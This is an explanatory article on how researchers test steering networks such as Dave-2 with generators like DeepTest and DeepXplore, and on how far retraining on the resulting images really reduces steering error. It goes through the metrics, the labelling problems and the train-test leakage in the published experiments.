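# Retraining steering networks on the test inputs that make them fail

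## How steering networks are trained, tested and retrained

A steering network is a neural network that predicts a steering angle from one or more camera images. Engineers train it on recordings of people driving instead of writing rules about lanes or kerbs, so its mistakes are hard to foresee. Since 2017, software testing researchers have built programs called test generators that search for these mistakes automatically. A test generator might add fog to a photograph of a road, or darken it, until the predicted angle goes wrong. Many of these researchers then add the resulting images to the training data, retrain the network, and report that it has become more accurate or more robust. It is less clear than their reports suggest how much this retraining achieves, and whether something simpler would achieve as much.

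### Learning to steer from recordings

The network usually tested is Dave-2, a small network that Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chipmaker Nvidia presented in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Their data-collection car recorded video from three cameras behind the windshield, along with the driver's steering. They paired single video frames with the steering command at that moment, written as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road, r is infinite and 1/r is zero. By the end of March 2016 they had collected about 72 hours of driving, most of it in central New Jersey.

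Dave-2 has nine layers. The first normalises the image, five convolutional layers extract visual features such as the edges of the road, and three fully connected layers turn those features into one number. The network has about 250,000 adjustable weights, which is very few by current standards. During training, a program compares the network's output with the driver's command and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

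The error in question is the mean squared error (MSE). For n images with labels $y_i$ and predictions $\hat{y}_i$,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose the driver steered 0°, 5° and −10° on three images, and the network predicts 1°, 3° and −6°. The errors are 1°, −2° and 4°. Their squares are 1, 4 and 16, so the MSE is 21/3 = 7 square degrees. The third image accounts for 16 of the 21 because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

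The MSE also depends on the unit used for the angles. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the test generator DeepTest, used public recordings from the online school Udacity, in which the steering angle never exceeds 25 degrees either way. They divided the angles by 25 to get values between −1 and 1. On that scale, the three predictions above have an MSE of 0.011. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports 1 − MSE as the "accuracy" of three Dave-2 variants, all of which score above 99.9%. This "accuracy" is not the share of correct answers, and it would change if the angles were in degrees.

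A network trained only on recordings of careful human driving slowly drifts off the road, because careful drivers rarely stray from the lane and the recordings hold few examples of how to get back. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added views from off-centre and rotated positions. Some came from the side cameras, and the team computed the rest by warping the image from the nearest camera. They chose the size of each shift or rotation at random, with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers. They labelled each new image with a command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the company's work, describes the same pairing of side-camera images with corrective steering. Nobody checked beforehand whether the network failed on the added images, so the procedure is ordinary data augmentation, which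 means training on randomly altered copies of the data.

An offline test of a steering network compares its predictions with the labels on recorded images, and usually yields an MSE. In a closed-loop test the network drives, on a road or in a simulator, and its outputs determine which image comes next. The Dave-2 team built a simulator that warped recorded video to match the position of a virtual car. Whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator recorded an intervention, which counted as six seconds without autonomy, so ten interventions in 600 seconds meant 90% autonomy. On a typical real drive between two New Jersey towns, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

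### Testing without a correct answer

Each recorded image comes with the steering angle the driver used, but an altered image, such as one with artificial fog, has no recorded angle because nobody drove in those conditions. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of telling whether an output is right.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose output is hard to check directly. Their examples come from ordinary programs. It is hard to check whether a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way roads. But a tester can run the program again with the start and destination swapped, and the distance must stay the same. If it differs, the program has a bug, even though the tester still does not know the true distance.

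A rule of this sort is a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on testing reinforcement-learning systems, gives the general form:

$$r_i(x, y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

If the inputs x and y are related by $r_i$, then the outputs of the program P must be related by $r_o$. For a steering network, let x be a clear image and y the same image with fog added. The road is the same in both, so the two predicted angles should differ by no more than some tolerance, say 2°. A network that outputs 3° on the clear image and 3.5° on the foggy one passes. If it outputs −6° on the foggy one, it breaks the relation, and the foggy image counts as a failure-inducing input.

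Passing such a test is weak evidence that a network steers correctly. A network that outputs zero for every image satisfies the fog relation perfectly but cannot take a bend, which is why *Gimitest* describes these relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The relation itself can also be flawed, with a tolerance so tight that it raises false alarms or so loose that it misses real errors. Tian and colleagues concede that the correct steering angle is no longer obvious after some alterations, such as rotating the image by 30 degrees.

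For years people wrote these relations by hand. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to derive them from German and Californian traffic rules, and image generators to make the altered scenes. Some of their relations require the car's behaviour to change. For example, the car should slow down after the generator adds a red light at an intersection.

### Neuron coverage

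A test generator can produce more images than anyone could use, so its designers want a way to choose which ones to make. For ordinary programs, the standard guide is code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Random tests will almost certainly miss a bug in a line that runs only for one rare input value, and low coverage is a warning that such lines exist.

Applied directly to a neural network the measure is useless, because the same code runs for every image. Pei and colleagues fed ten random images to each of their three driving networks and executed 100% of the code. They proposed counting neurons instead. For a set of inputs T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t,

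$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. Take a network of ten neurons. A clear image activates neurons 1 to 4 and its foggy copy activates neurons 3 to 6, so the pair activates six different neurons and the coverage is 60%. (The formula as Pei and colleagues print it has "for all" inputs, which would give 20% here, but their text and their experiments count a neuron as soon as one input activates it.) By this measure the ten random images that had executed all of the code reached only 2.5% to 3.9% coverage, at a threshold of 0.75.

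Applying code coverage to neurons assumes that different neurons respond to different features of an image, so neurons that have stayed silent represent behaviour that no test has touched. Neuron coverage is less exact than code coverage because a line of code either runs or does not, while a neuron's output varies by degree and the tester picks the threshold. Tian and colleagues used 0.2 and Pei and colleagues used values from 0 to 0.75, so coverage percentages from different papers are not comparable. A few images can also be enough to produce high coverage. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, cite a case in which 25 randomly chosen images brought a classifier of handwritten digits close to 100% coverage. An experiment with person detectors has directly tested whether guidance by coverage produces better images for retraining.

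### The retraining loop

Retraining on failures follows much the same steps whichever test generator supplies the images.

1. Generate. The test generator alters seed images, the original images that already have labels.
2. Keep the failures. The tester runs the network on the altered images and sets aside those on which its output breaks the relation.
3. Label them. Usually each altered image inherits the angle of its seed image. Pei and colleagues, who compare several networks on the same input, propose taking the majority's answer as the label.
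4. Add the labelled failures to the training data.
5. Train, either from scratch on the enlarged data or by fine-tuning, which starts from the existing weights and runs briefly.
6. Test again, and compare the error with that of the original network.

Labelling is the easiest step to get wrong. Adding fog to an image doesn't move the road, so the original steering angle is still correct. But if a sideways shift represents a car that has left the lane centre, the angle has to change, and Bojarski and colleagues changed the label in that case. Keeping the original angle would train the network to stay off-centre.

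The loop resembles two other ways of training on altered images, and much of the argument about its value turns on the differences. Suppose the alteration is fog of varying density. With ordinary data augmentation, the engineer gives each training image a random density and never asks how the network copes. With retraining on failures, the tester takes a finished network, finds the foggy images on which it errs, and adds those. The choice reflects the old network's weaknesses, and the added images stay the same while the new network trains. Worst-case training repeats the search all the way through. At every step the training program tries several densities on each image and trains on the one with the largest error for the network as it then is:

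$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{d}\,\bigl(f_w(x_i^{d}) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights w, and $x_i^{d}$ is image i with fog of density d. Replacing the maximum over d with a random draw gives ordinary augmentation, which takes far less computation because it doesn't search for the bad cases.

The case for retraining on failures is usually based on an analogy with software. Tian and colleagues liken a network's errors to logic bugs, which developers find and patch, and write that adding the error-inducing inputs to the training data can fix them. There are reasons to doubt this assumption. A programmer patches a bug by editing a few lines, whereas retraining can change every weight in the network, including those behind answers that were already right. A steering network also has no faulty part that one could isolate and replace. Bojarski and colleagues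 remark that in Dave-2 the layers that extract features are not clearly separate from those that steer.

A retrained network can score well on its training target, the mean squared error (MSE) over all images, without improving on the failures. When 100 failures are added to 10,000 ordinary images, they make up about 1% of the data. If training brings the MSE on the ordinary images down to 5 but leaves it at 50 on the failures, the overall MSE is 5.4, only slightly worse than if training had fixed every failure.

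People who repair networks are cautious about retraining. *PRUNE* (2025), which proposes attaching small patches to a network instead, points out that retraining and fine-tuning are not guaranteed to remove errors or to avoid introducing new ones. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, write from experience at Fujitsu that retraining "does not always correct the desired defects". Their own technique adjusts only a few weights in a classifier of car images, but when they tried to rule out every new error on both the training and the test images, the number of repairs fell to about zero or one.

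*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements, covering 16 repair methods on five image classifiers. The six methods that adjust the whole network, mostly by retraining or fine-tuning it, did best. On average, they corrected about 15% of a classifier's errors but changed its answer from right to wrong on 1.94% of all test inputs. The mean relative gain in accuracy was only 0.17%. Across all 16 methods, only 11 of 63 combinations of method and classifier corrected more than 5% of the errors without a loss of accuracy. These percentages do not carry over to steering networks, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong while a steering error varies in size. But steering networks probably share the mechanism behind these results, in which training on new data changes weights that the network also uses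 for other inputs.

### Five checks

Error can fall after retraining for several reasons, and only some of them would make a car safer. Five checks help tell these reasons apart.

1. The test images come from recordings that the network did not train on. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical: at ten frames per second, a car doing 54 km/h moves 1.5 metres from one frame to the next. Bojarski and colleagues sampled no faster than that because the extra images would have been too similar to be of much use. If an experimenter shuffles the frames of one drive and splits them at random, most test images have a near-twin in the training data. You and colleagues found a cruder leak in some studies of network repair, which had used part of the test set for the repair itself.

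2. The test includes alterations that the network did not train on. A network retrained on artificial fog may have learned to cope with one particular fog filter and nothing else. Lower error in rain or glare would be better evidence of robustness.

3. A comparison network gets equally many ordinary augmented images. It should also train for as long, and on the same kinds of alteration. Otherwise the gain may come from the extra data, or from having any foggy images at all, and the work of finding failures may have added nothing.

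4. The experimenter measures accuracy on unaltered images, before and after. Most driving happens in ordinary conditions, and a network that improves in fog while getting worse in sunshine is a poor bargain. The average alone can mislead here too, since a steady MSE may hide a few large new errors.

5. The retrained network drives in a closed-loop test. Imagine one network that steers 1° too far to the left on every image of a recording and another that errs by 1° to the left and right in turn. Both have an MSE of 1 square degree, but the first will tend to pull the car out of its lane while the second merely wobbles. Codevilla (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, reports that a network with very low prediction error can be catastrophically bad at driving, and that one with relatively high error may drive well. Prediction error on side-camera images tracked driving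 performance better than error on the forward view alone, so an experimenter without a simulator can at least improve the offline test.

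## DeepTest: retraining one network on artificial rain and fog

DeepTest, Tian and colleagues' test generator, is mainly for finding errors. They ran it on three steering networks, counted thousands of wrong outputs, and then retrained one of the networks on artificial rain and fog. They describe the retraining in one short passage and a three-row table, and the main result is an improvement of up to 46%.

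### Three networks and nine alterations

All three networks came from a Udacity competition to predict the steering angle from a car's camera images. Rambo finished second, Chauffeur third and Epoch sixth. Rambo merges three convolutional networks, two of them inspired by Dave-2, and uses the differences between three consecutive images as input. Chauffeur extracts features from each image with one network and passes the features of the last 100 images to a second network, which predicts the angle. Epoch is the simplest, a single convolutional network that takes one image at a time as input. Its trained weights were not public, so Tian and colleagues trained it themselves on Udacity's recordings, following the developer's instructions. They later retrained this copy, which started with an error of 0.10, slightly worse than the 0.08 reported for the original.

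DeepTest alters images in nine ways. It can brighten an image by adding a constant to every pixel, or raise the contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. It can shift, scale, shear or rotate the image, which moves the pixels without changing their colours. It can also blur the image, or add fog or rain. Most of these come in ten strengths. For example, shifts run from 10 to 100 pixels and rotations from 3 to 30 degrees.

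For fog and rain, the team combined filters from Adobe Photoshop. *DeepRoad* (2018), which presents a rival test generator, criticises both effects as unrealistic and describes the rain as a group of lines added over the original image. Real rain also makes the road shine and leaves drops on the windscreen. Tian and colleagues accept that their pictures may not match real weather exactly, since the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops vary too much. (In a later experiment, described below, a program learns to generate fog that misleads the network.)

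### The coverage-guided search

The nine alterations can be combined in far too many ways to try them all. DeepTest therefore searches for combinations that raise neuron coverage, starting from a stack of seed images:

1. Take the top image from the stack.
2. Pick two alterations at random strengths and apply them. If an alteration has recently raised coverage, use it again as one of the two.
3. If the new image activates a neuron that no earlier image activated, keep it, put it on the stack, and remember its two alterations for reuse.
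4. After a fixed number of failed tries, give up on the image and move to the next.

The search is greedy, so it keeps any image that immediately raises coverage, without looking ahead. In the published code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, the script for Chauffeur has a bug that restores the starting image between the two alterations, so only the second takes effect. Alterations still accumulate, because each image the search keeps becomes a starting point for more.

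From 100 seed images, the guided search produced 221 new images for Epoch and raised coverage from 25% to 51%. Tian and colleagues also made 7,000 images from the same seeds without the search, each with a single alteration, and reached only 41%. But only the searched images could combine several alterations, so a fair test of the guidance would have compared them with images made by combining alterations at random.

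Tian and colleagues also checked whether coverage varies with the steering angle. For Epoch, the two tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean they always do). For Chauffeur and Rambo, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.11, which are statistically significant in a large sample but very weak. None of these correlations is between coverage and steering error.

### Deciding which predictions are wrong

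DeepTest checks the network's output on an altered image with this relation:

$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the driver's steering angle on seed image i, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's prediction after alteration t, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. If the original MSE is 0.01 and λ is 5, the squared error on an altered image may be at most 0.05. If the driver steered 0.10 and the network predicts 0.30 in fog, the squared error is 0.04 and the image passes. If the network predicts 0.35, the squared error is 0.0625 and the image counts as a failure.

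This formula measures error against the driver's angle and does not use the network's prediction on the clear image. If the network in the example already predicts 0.35 on the clear image, and fog leaves that prediction unchanged, the result still counts as a failure. Some of the failures that DeepTest attributes to an alteration may therefore be errors that the network also makes on the clear image.

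The number of failures also depends heavily on λ. Across the three networks, Tian and colleagues found 9,018 failures in fog and 6,133 in rain with λ at 1, but 2,801 in fog and 63 in rain with λ at 10. They settled on 5, which gave 6,339 failures over all alterations. They checked these by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

False alarms arise because an altered image keeps its seed's label even when the alteration, such as a sideways shift, changes the correct steering angle. Epoch's developer adjusted the label in such cases, as the Dave-2 team had. In *CNN Model Comparison in Udacity's Driving Simulator*, published in Towards Data Science, he estimates that the side cameras see the road about 60 pixels off-centre in images 320 pixels wide, and he corrects their steering angles by 6.25 degrees. He corrects horizontally shifted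 images in the same way. DeepTest shifts images by up to 100 pixels but keeps the original steering angle. If the camera views are similar, a 100-pixel shift in Udacity's 640-pixel-wide images would need a correction of about 5 degrees at his rate. The false alarms that Tian and colleagues print include an image shifted by 50 pixels, on which Epoch's output was safe.

Their remedy is a filter. For each alteration at each strength, they compute the network's MSE over all images altered that way, and they count failures only if

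$$|\mathrm{MSE}_{(trans,\,param)} - \mathrm{MSE}_{org}| \le \varepsilon$$

With ε set to 0.03, DeepTest discards a 30-degree rotation if it raises the network's MSE by more than 0.03. The reasoning is that if the error rises on nearly every image, the labels have probably become wrong.

However, a high error may come from the network rather than from a wrong label. If a network cannot cope with bright light, its error rises on every brightened image, and the filter discards the brightness test as invalid. The filter is therefore most likely to hide the network's worst weaknesses. To tell a bad label from a bad network, a tester needs evidence from outside the network, such as a person's judgement or the geometry of the camera. Tian and colleagues do not apply the filter to rain or fog, because they hold that weather should not change the steering angle, or to images from the guided search,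 which mix several alterations. A later study of distorted images, described below, also excludes invalid alterations.

Rain and fog were sensible choices for the retraining experiment because they are among the alterations least likely to make the label wrong, and wrong labels do more harm in retraining than in testing.

### The retraining experiment

Tian and colleagues made rainy and foggy versions of the images in HMB_3, a recording from Udacity's data. They added a random 66% of the altered images to Epoch's original training data and retrained the network. They tested the old and retrained networks on the remaining 34% and on the unaltered versions of those images.

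| Test images | Error before | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |

The headline improvement of 46% is for rain. On unaltered images the improvement was 10%, and this figure is uncertain because the errors are reported to only two decimals. The fall from 0.10 to 0.09 could be a fall from 0.105 to 0.085, which is 19%, or almost no change. Tian and colleagues call all three improvements significant, but they give no statistical test and no results from repeated training runs. Still, the results on unaltered images show no sign that retraining for bad weather made the network steer worse in good weather.

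*Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software*, Tian's doctoral thesis (2021), describes the result more broadly. Tian writes of retraining "these self-driving car models", in the plural, and concludes that "those bugs can be fixed after retraining". The experiment covered only Epoch, and it measured average error over all the test images, not how many of the failures remained.

### Converting the errors to degrees

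The table's figures are labelled mean squared errors (MSE), but they are almost certainly root mean squared errors (RMSE). Udacity scored the competition by RMSE, according to *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019). ARiSE-Lab's published scripts for measuring the three networks' accuracy also take the square root of the average squared error and print the result as "mse".

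The spread of the steering angles also suggests that Epoch's error of 0.10 is an RMSE, not an MSE. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) reports that the angles in Udacity's data have a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of 0.27. A network that always predicts zero would therefore have an RMSE of about 0.27 and an MSE of about 0.07. An MSE of 0.10 would make Epoch worse than that network, while an RMSE of 0.10 is a respectable score. DeepTest's code has no script for the retraining step, so this reading depends on the retraining table using the same measure as the rest of the DeepTest paper. It very likely does, since the table lists the same error for Epoch on original images, 0.10, as the paper reports elsewhere.

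If the figures are RMSE, the percentage reductions in MSE are different: 71% in rain (from 0.0169 to 0.0049), 69% in fog and 19% on unaltered images. This uncertainty also affects the count of failures. With λ at 5, the relation allows an error of 0.22 if the program uses Epoch's true MSE of 0.01, but 0.71 if it mistakenly uses the RMSE of 0.10.

Tian and colleagues also describe a scale for the steering angles that does not fit the recordings from the road. They write that angles of up to 25 degrees were divided by 25, which is the scale of Udacity's driving simulator, as Epoch's developer explains in Towards Data Science. Chernikova and colleagues give the same scale, but their values run from −2.05 to 1.9. On that scale, −2.05 would mean an angle of 51 degrees, more than the front wheels of an ordinary car can turn. The script that extracts HMB_3 stores the angle of the steering wheel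 as the car recorded it, without dividing it.

The likeliest explanation is that the values are radians of steering-wheel rotation, since radians are the standard unit in the robotics software that made the recordings. The largest value would then be a turn of the wheel by 117 degrees, which is plausible on the tight bends that Du and colleagues describe in the data. The two readings give quite different errors in degrees:

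| Test images | If the scale is 1/25 of a degree | If the values are radians at the steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.5° → 2.3° | 5.7° → 5.2° |
| Fog | 4.5° → 2.5° | 10.3° → 5.7° |
| Rain | 3.3° → 1.8° | 7.4° → 4.0° |

A steering wheel typically turns about fifteen times as far as the front wheels. If the second reading is right, the improvement on unaltered images is about half a degree at the steering wheel and a few hundredths of a degree at the front wheels. In fog, it is about 0.3 degrees at the front wheels. Recorded images can't show whether a car would drive noticeably better, and Tian and colleagues ran no closed-loop test.

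### Were the added images failures?

Tian and colleagues altered the images from HMB_3 and drew from the altered images at random. They do not describe choosing images on which Epoch failed, or images that raised neuron coverage, though the experiment is often taken as evidence that retraining on failures works.

Epoch probably handled most of these images acceptably. With λ at 5, Rambo failed on 4,112 different foggy images, so DeepTest must have made at least that many. Epoch failed on 135, which is at most about 3% if it ran on the same images. In rain it had only 64 failures. The images added for retraining were also made by applying two fixed filters to a single recording, and nobody tested beforehand which of them the network needed. The second step of the usual retraining loop is therefore missing, and the method is close to ordinary data augmentation with artificial weather.

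This makes the result less relevant to the question of whether test generators find useful training data. A comparison that could have answered this question would have taken little extra work. One training set could have included Epoch's 199 failures in rain and fog, and another could have included 199 randomly chosen rainy and foggy images. If the network trained on failures had done better on new images, the search for failures would have been worthwhile. The coverage-guided search had no role in the retraining, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether that search finds useful training data.

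### Near-identical frames in training and testing

Because HMB_3 was split at random, almost every test image probably had a nearly identical image in the training data. Chernikova and colleagues count 33,608 images in Udacity's training data, and the five drives that Du and colleagues list for it last 1,694 seconds in total, so the camera took about 20 images a second. That is twice the rate the Dave-2 team thought worth using.

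HMB_3 presumably has the same frame rate, and the extraction script from ARiSE-Lab keeps every image taken above a minimum speed. If each altered image had a 66% chance of going into the training data, the chance that the foggy versions of the frames just before and after a foggy test image were both left out is 0.34², or 12%. The chance that the two frames before and the two after were all left out is 0.34⁴, or 1.3%. So almost 99% of the test images would have had a training image in the same weather from within a tenth of a second. A network could score well on such a test by remembering roughly what the driver did at each point on the road.

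The training and test images may have overlapped even more closely. Tian and colleagues describe a random sample of altered images. If they sampled the rainy and foggy images separately, the foggy copy of a rainy test image, which has the same view of the road and the same steering angle, had a 66% chance of being in the training data.

Epoch's errors before and after retraining suggest that it memorized some of the rainy frames. Before retraining, its error was higher in rain than on unaltered images, 0.13 against 0.10. Afterwards it was lower in rain, 0.07 against 0.09, on the same stretch of road. If the network had only learned to ignore the streaks of rain, its error in rain should have fallen only to about the level on clear images. Its training data included rainy versions of neighbouring frames but not the clear versions of these frames, so memorization would explain why it steered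 better in rain than in clear weather. The difference could also be due to chance variation in a single training run.

The fog result looks more like real learning. After retraining, the error on foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10, almost exactly the level on unaltered images, as expected if the network had learned to steer despite the fog. But training and testing used the same fog filter.

A better test would have used the separate recording of 5,615 images that Udacity had released for the final round of the competition. The scripts from ARiSE-Lab already load it to measure the accuracy of the original networks. Rainy and foggy versions of that recording would have shown whether the retrained network could cope with the weather on a road it had not just trained on. The next best option was to train on the first two-thirds of HMB_3 and test on the last third, leaving out a few seconds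 in between.

### A new road as well as new weather

Epoch's original training data did not include HMB_3, which ARiSE-Lab lists as a test recording. Retraining therefore gave the network both images with rain and fog and images of a road it had never seen. Every test image came from that same road, so either addition could have contributed to all three reductions in error.

The results limit how much familiarity with the road can explain. The unaltered test images show the same bends as the foggy ones, so a network that had only learned the road better should have improved on both. The retrained network improved by 0.08 in fog and only 0.01 on the unaltered images, so most of the gain in fog has something to do with the fog. But the gain on unaltered images is the only evidence that retraining helped in ordinary driving, and it is small enough for familiarity to explain all of it.

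Two comparison networks would have separated the effect of the new road from the effect of the weather. One would train on the original data plus unaltered images from HMB_3, and the other on rainy and foggy versions of the original training recordings, without HMB_3. Tian and colleagues trained neither. They also did not test the retrained network on weather or lighting that was missing from its training data, although they had already made tens of thousands of images with altered brightness, contrast and blur. Running the retrained Epoch network on those images would have shown whether training on rain and fog also helps with other changes to the image.

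The choice of comparison would have mattered, because ordinary augmentation does not always help. Du and colleagues trained Dave-2 on Udacity's recordings at three levels of augmentation. With only mirrored and cropped images, the network reached an RMSE of 0.09 on validation images. Small rotations, shifts and brightness changes raised the error to 0.10. Stronger versions of these changes, together with large shadows, raised it to 0.19, not much better than always predicting zero. Du and colleagues suspect that the network needed longer training to benefit from the altered images. The errors at the two milder settings differ by 0.01, which is as much as Epoch gained on unaltered images.

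## Retraining Dave-2 on a hundred DeepXplore images

DeepXplore, the test generator that introduced neuron coverage, keeps only images on which similar networks disagree. Retraining on these images is therefore closer to retraining on failures than Tian and colleagues' work with Epoch, which they retrained on rain and fog images without first checking which ones it got wrong. Pei and colleagues retrained small classifiers of handwritten digits on DeepXplore's output. A year later, another team did the same with Dave-2, using only a hundred images at a time, and the network's error on DeepXplore's images fell by up to 87%.

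### Searching for images on which networks disagree

DeepXplore needs at least two networks with the same task. For driving, Pei and colleagues used Dave-2 and two variants of it, one with fewer layers and one without the first normalisation layer. If the networks give different answers to the same image, at least one of them must be wrong, and nobody has to know the right answer to see that. The search works as follows:

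1. Take a seed image on which all the networks agree.
2. Pick one network at random to separate from the others.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect a score, and alter the image in the direction that raises the score.
4. Repeat until the chosen network gives a different answer from the rest, then keep the image.

The score has three parts:

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

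In this formula, c is the class that all the networks gave the seed image, $F_k(x)[c]$ is network k's confidence in that class, and j is the chosen network. The last term is the output of a neuron n that no earlier image has activated, so raising it tends to raise neuron coverage. Suppose three classifiers are each 95% confident that a digit is a 7. With $\lambda_1$ at 1 and the coverage term left out, the score is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.95. If a change to the image lowers the chosen classifier's confidence to 30% and the other two to 90% and 85%, the score rises to 1.45.

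Pei and colleagues wrote this formula for classifiers. A steering network has no classes, so disagreement has to mean that the predicted angles differ by a lot. In their best-known example, Dave-2 correctly turns left on one image and turns right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

DeepXplore restricts how its search can change an image, because a search that could change any pixel would soon produce images no camera could take. It can lighten or darken the whole image uniformly, cover part of it with a single small rectangle, or scatter tiny black patches over it to imitate dirt on the lens. The driver's steering angle for the seed image is still the correct label unless a rectangle hides something important.

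From 2,000 seed images, the search found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three driving networks. A disagreement means that at least one of the networks was wrong, but the one that someone later retrains may have been right.

Pei and colleagues also tested what the coverage term adds, on images of digits. In three experiments, turning it on raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They argue that the loss is worthwhile because the images become 7% to 30% more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the distance between each generated image and its seed, which shows how heavily DeepXplore altered the image. A thousand images darkened in the same way would score well if they were dark enough. Pei and colleagues did not retrain any network on images made without the coverage term, so their results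 don't show whether the term makes the images more useful for training.

### Retraining digit classifiers

Pei and colleagues ran the retraining experiment on three versions of LeNet, a small classifier, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. They added 100 DeepXplore images, labelled by majority vote, to the training data and trained for five more epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, they instead added 100 randomly selected digits or 100 adversarial images, which contain tiny changes calculated to fool a network. On average, accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more with the DeepXplore images than with either of the other sets.

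DeepXplore did not retrain the driving networks. Majority voting would be harder to apply to them, since three networks can easily predict three different steering angles.

The comparison with random digits is a strength of this design because it controls for the number of added images and the extra training. Tian and colleagues made no similar comparison. But the random digits were presumably unaltered, while DeepXplore had changed the lighting in its digits. Training a classifier on digits with randomly altered brightness would have shown whether the search for disagreements was necessary.

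It is also unclear what the classifiers improved at, because Pei and colleagues do not say which images they used for testing. Before retraining, the three networks scored 98.3%, 98.6% and 99.0% on the standard test digits. Each had less than two points to gain, so a three-point lead on those digits would be possible only if the comparison networks had got worse. The test may instead have included altered images, in which case the DeepXplore group had the advantage of training on the same kind of alteration.

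### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, asked which of a test generator's images are worth training on. They considered neuron coverage too coarse to decide this, because it counts neurons over a whole set of images and reveals little about any single one. Dave-2's coverage also changed little when they added three batches of 700 DeepXplore images to 5,614 ordinary test images, rising from 79.6% to 83.1%.

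Their alternative, surprise adequacy, measures how unlike the training data an input is, based on the network's activations. They run the network on every training image and record the outputs of the neurons in one layer as a list of numbers, called the image's activation trace. A new image is surprising if its trace lies far from where the training traces cluster.

There are two versions. One compares the distance to the nearest trace of the same class with the distance between classes, so it suits only classifiers. For Dave-2 they used the likelihood-based version, which estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new one:

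$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i \in T} K_H\bigl(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat{f}(x)$$

T is the training set, α(x) is the activation trace of image x, and $K_H$ is a bell curve whose width depends on H. Each training image has a bell curve centred on its trace, and the density at any point is the average height of these curves.

For example, a layer might have a single neuron that outputs 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on three training images. With a bell curve of standard deviation 0.1 around each output, a new image with an output of 0.5, in the middle of the cluster, has a density of 2.94 and a surprise of −1.1. An image with an output of 0.9 has a density of only 0.015 and a surprise of 4.2. The calculation needs no labels, so it is easy to run on thousands of images before anyone decides what to do with them.

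Classifiers do tend to make more errors on surprising images. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary test images fell as they included more surprising ones. For steering, they inspected the images by eye and noted that the more surprising ones are harder for people to make out. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023), an extended version of the study, adds that some DeepXplore images with little visible distortion scored as very surprising for Dave-2, apparently because they had a brownish tinge that is rare in the training data. An unusual colour does not necessarily make an image harder to steer by.

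### Five epochs on a hundred images

Kim and colleagues took the trained Dave-2 network that Pei and colleagues had published and generated three sets of DeepXplore images: one with a single black rectangle, one with several, and one with altered lighting. They defined four overlapping ranges of surprise, covering the lowest quarter of the scale, the lower half, the lower three-quarters, and the whole scale. From each range they drew 100 images at random and trained Dave-2 on them for five more epochs. They did this 20 times for each combination of range and alteration. They expected the wider ranges to work better because those ranges contain more varied images.

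The table gives the average MSE on each set of generated images, with the standard deviation over the 20 runs.

| Range of surprise | One rectangle | Several rectangles | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.4212 | 0.0964 | 0.3822 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0586 ± 0.0142 | 0.0539 ± 0.0003 | 0.0573 ± 0.0057 |
| Lower half | 0.0540 ± 0.0012 | 0.0562 ± 0.0060 | 0.0560 ± 0.0042 |
| Lower three-quarters | 0.0554 ± 0.0041 | 0.0544 ± 0.0009 | 0.0570 ± 0.0133 |
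| Whole scale | 0.0553 ± 0.0028 | 0.0561 ± 0.0042 | 0.0601 ± 0.0111 |

Retraining reduced the error by about 86% for one rectangle, 43% for several and 85% for lighting. The choice of range made little difference. For one rectangle, the errors for the best and worst ranges differed by 0.005, while retraining lowered the error by more than 0.36. The whole scale, which should have done best, came second for one rectangle, third for several and last for lighting.

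Chance could account for most of these differences. The standard error of an average over 20 runs is the standard deviation divided by √20 (about 4.5). For one rectangle and for lighting, no range differs from the best one by more than two standard errors of the difference. For several rectangles, two ranges differ from the best by slightly more than that, but the best range was the narrowest, contrary to the prediction.

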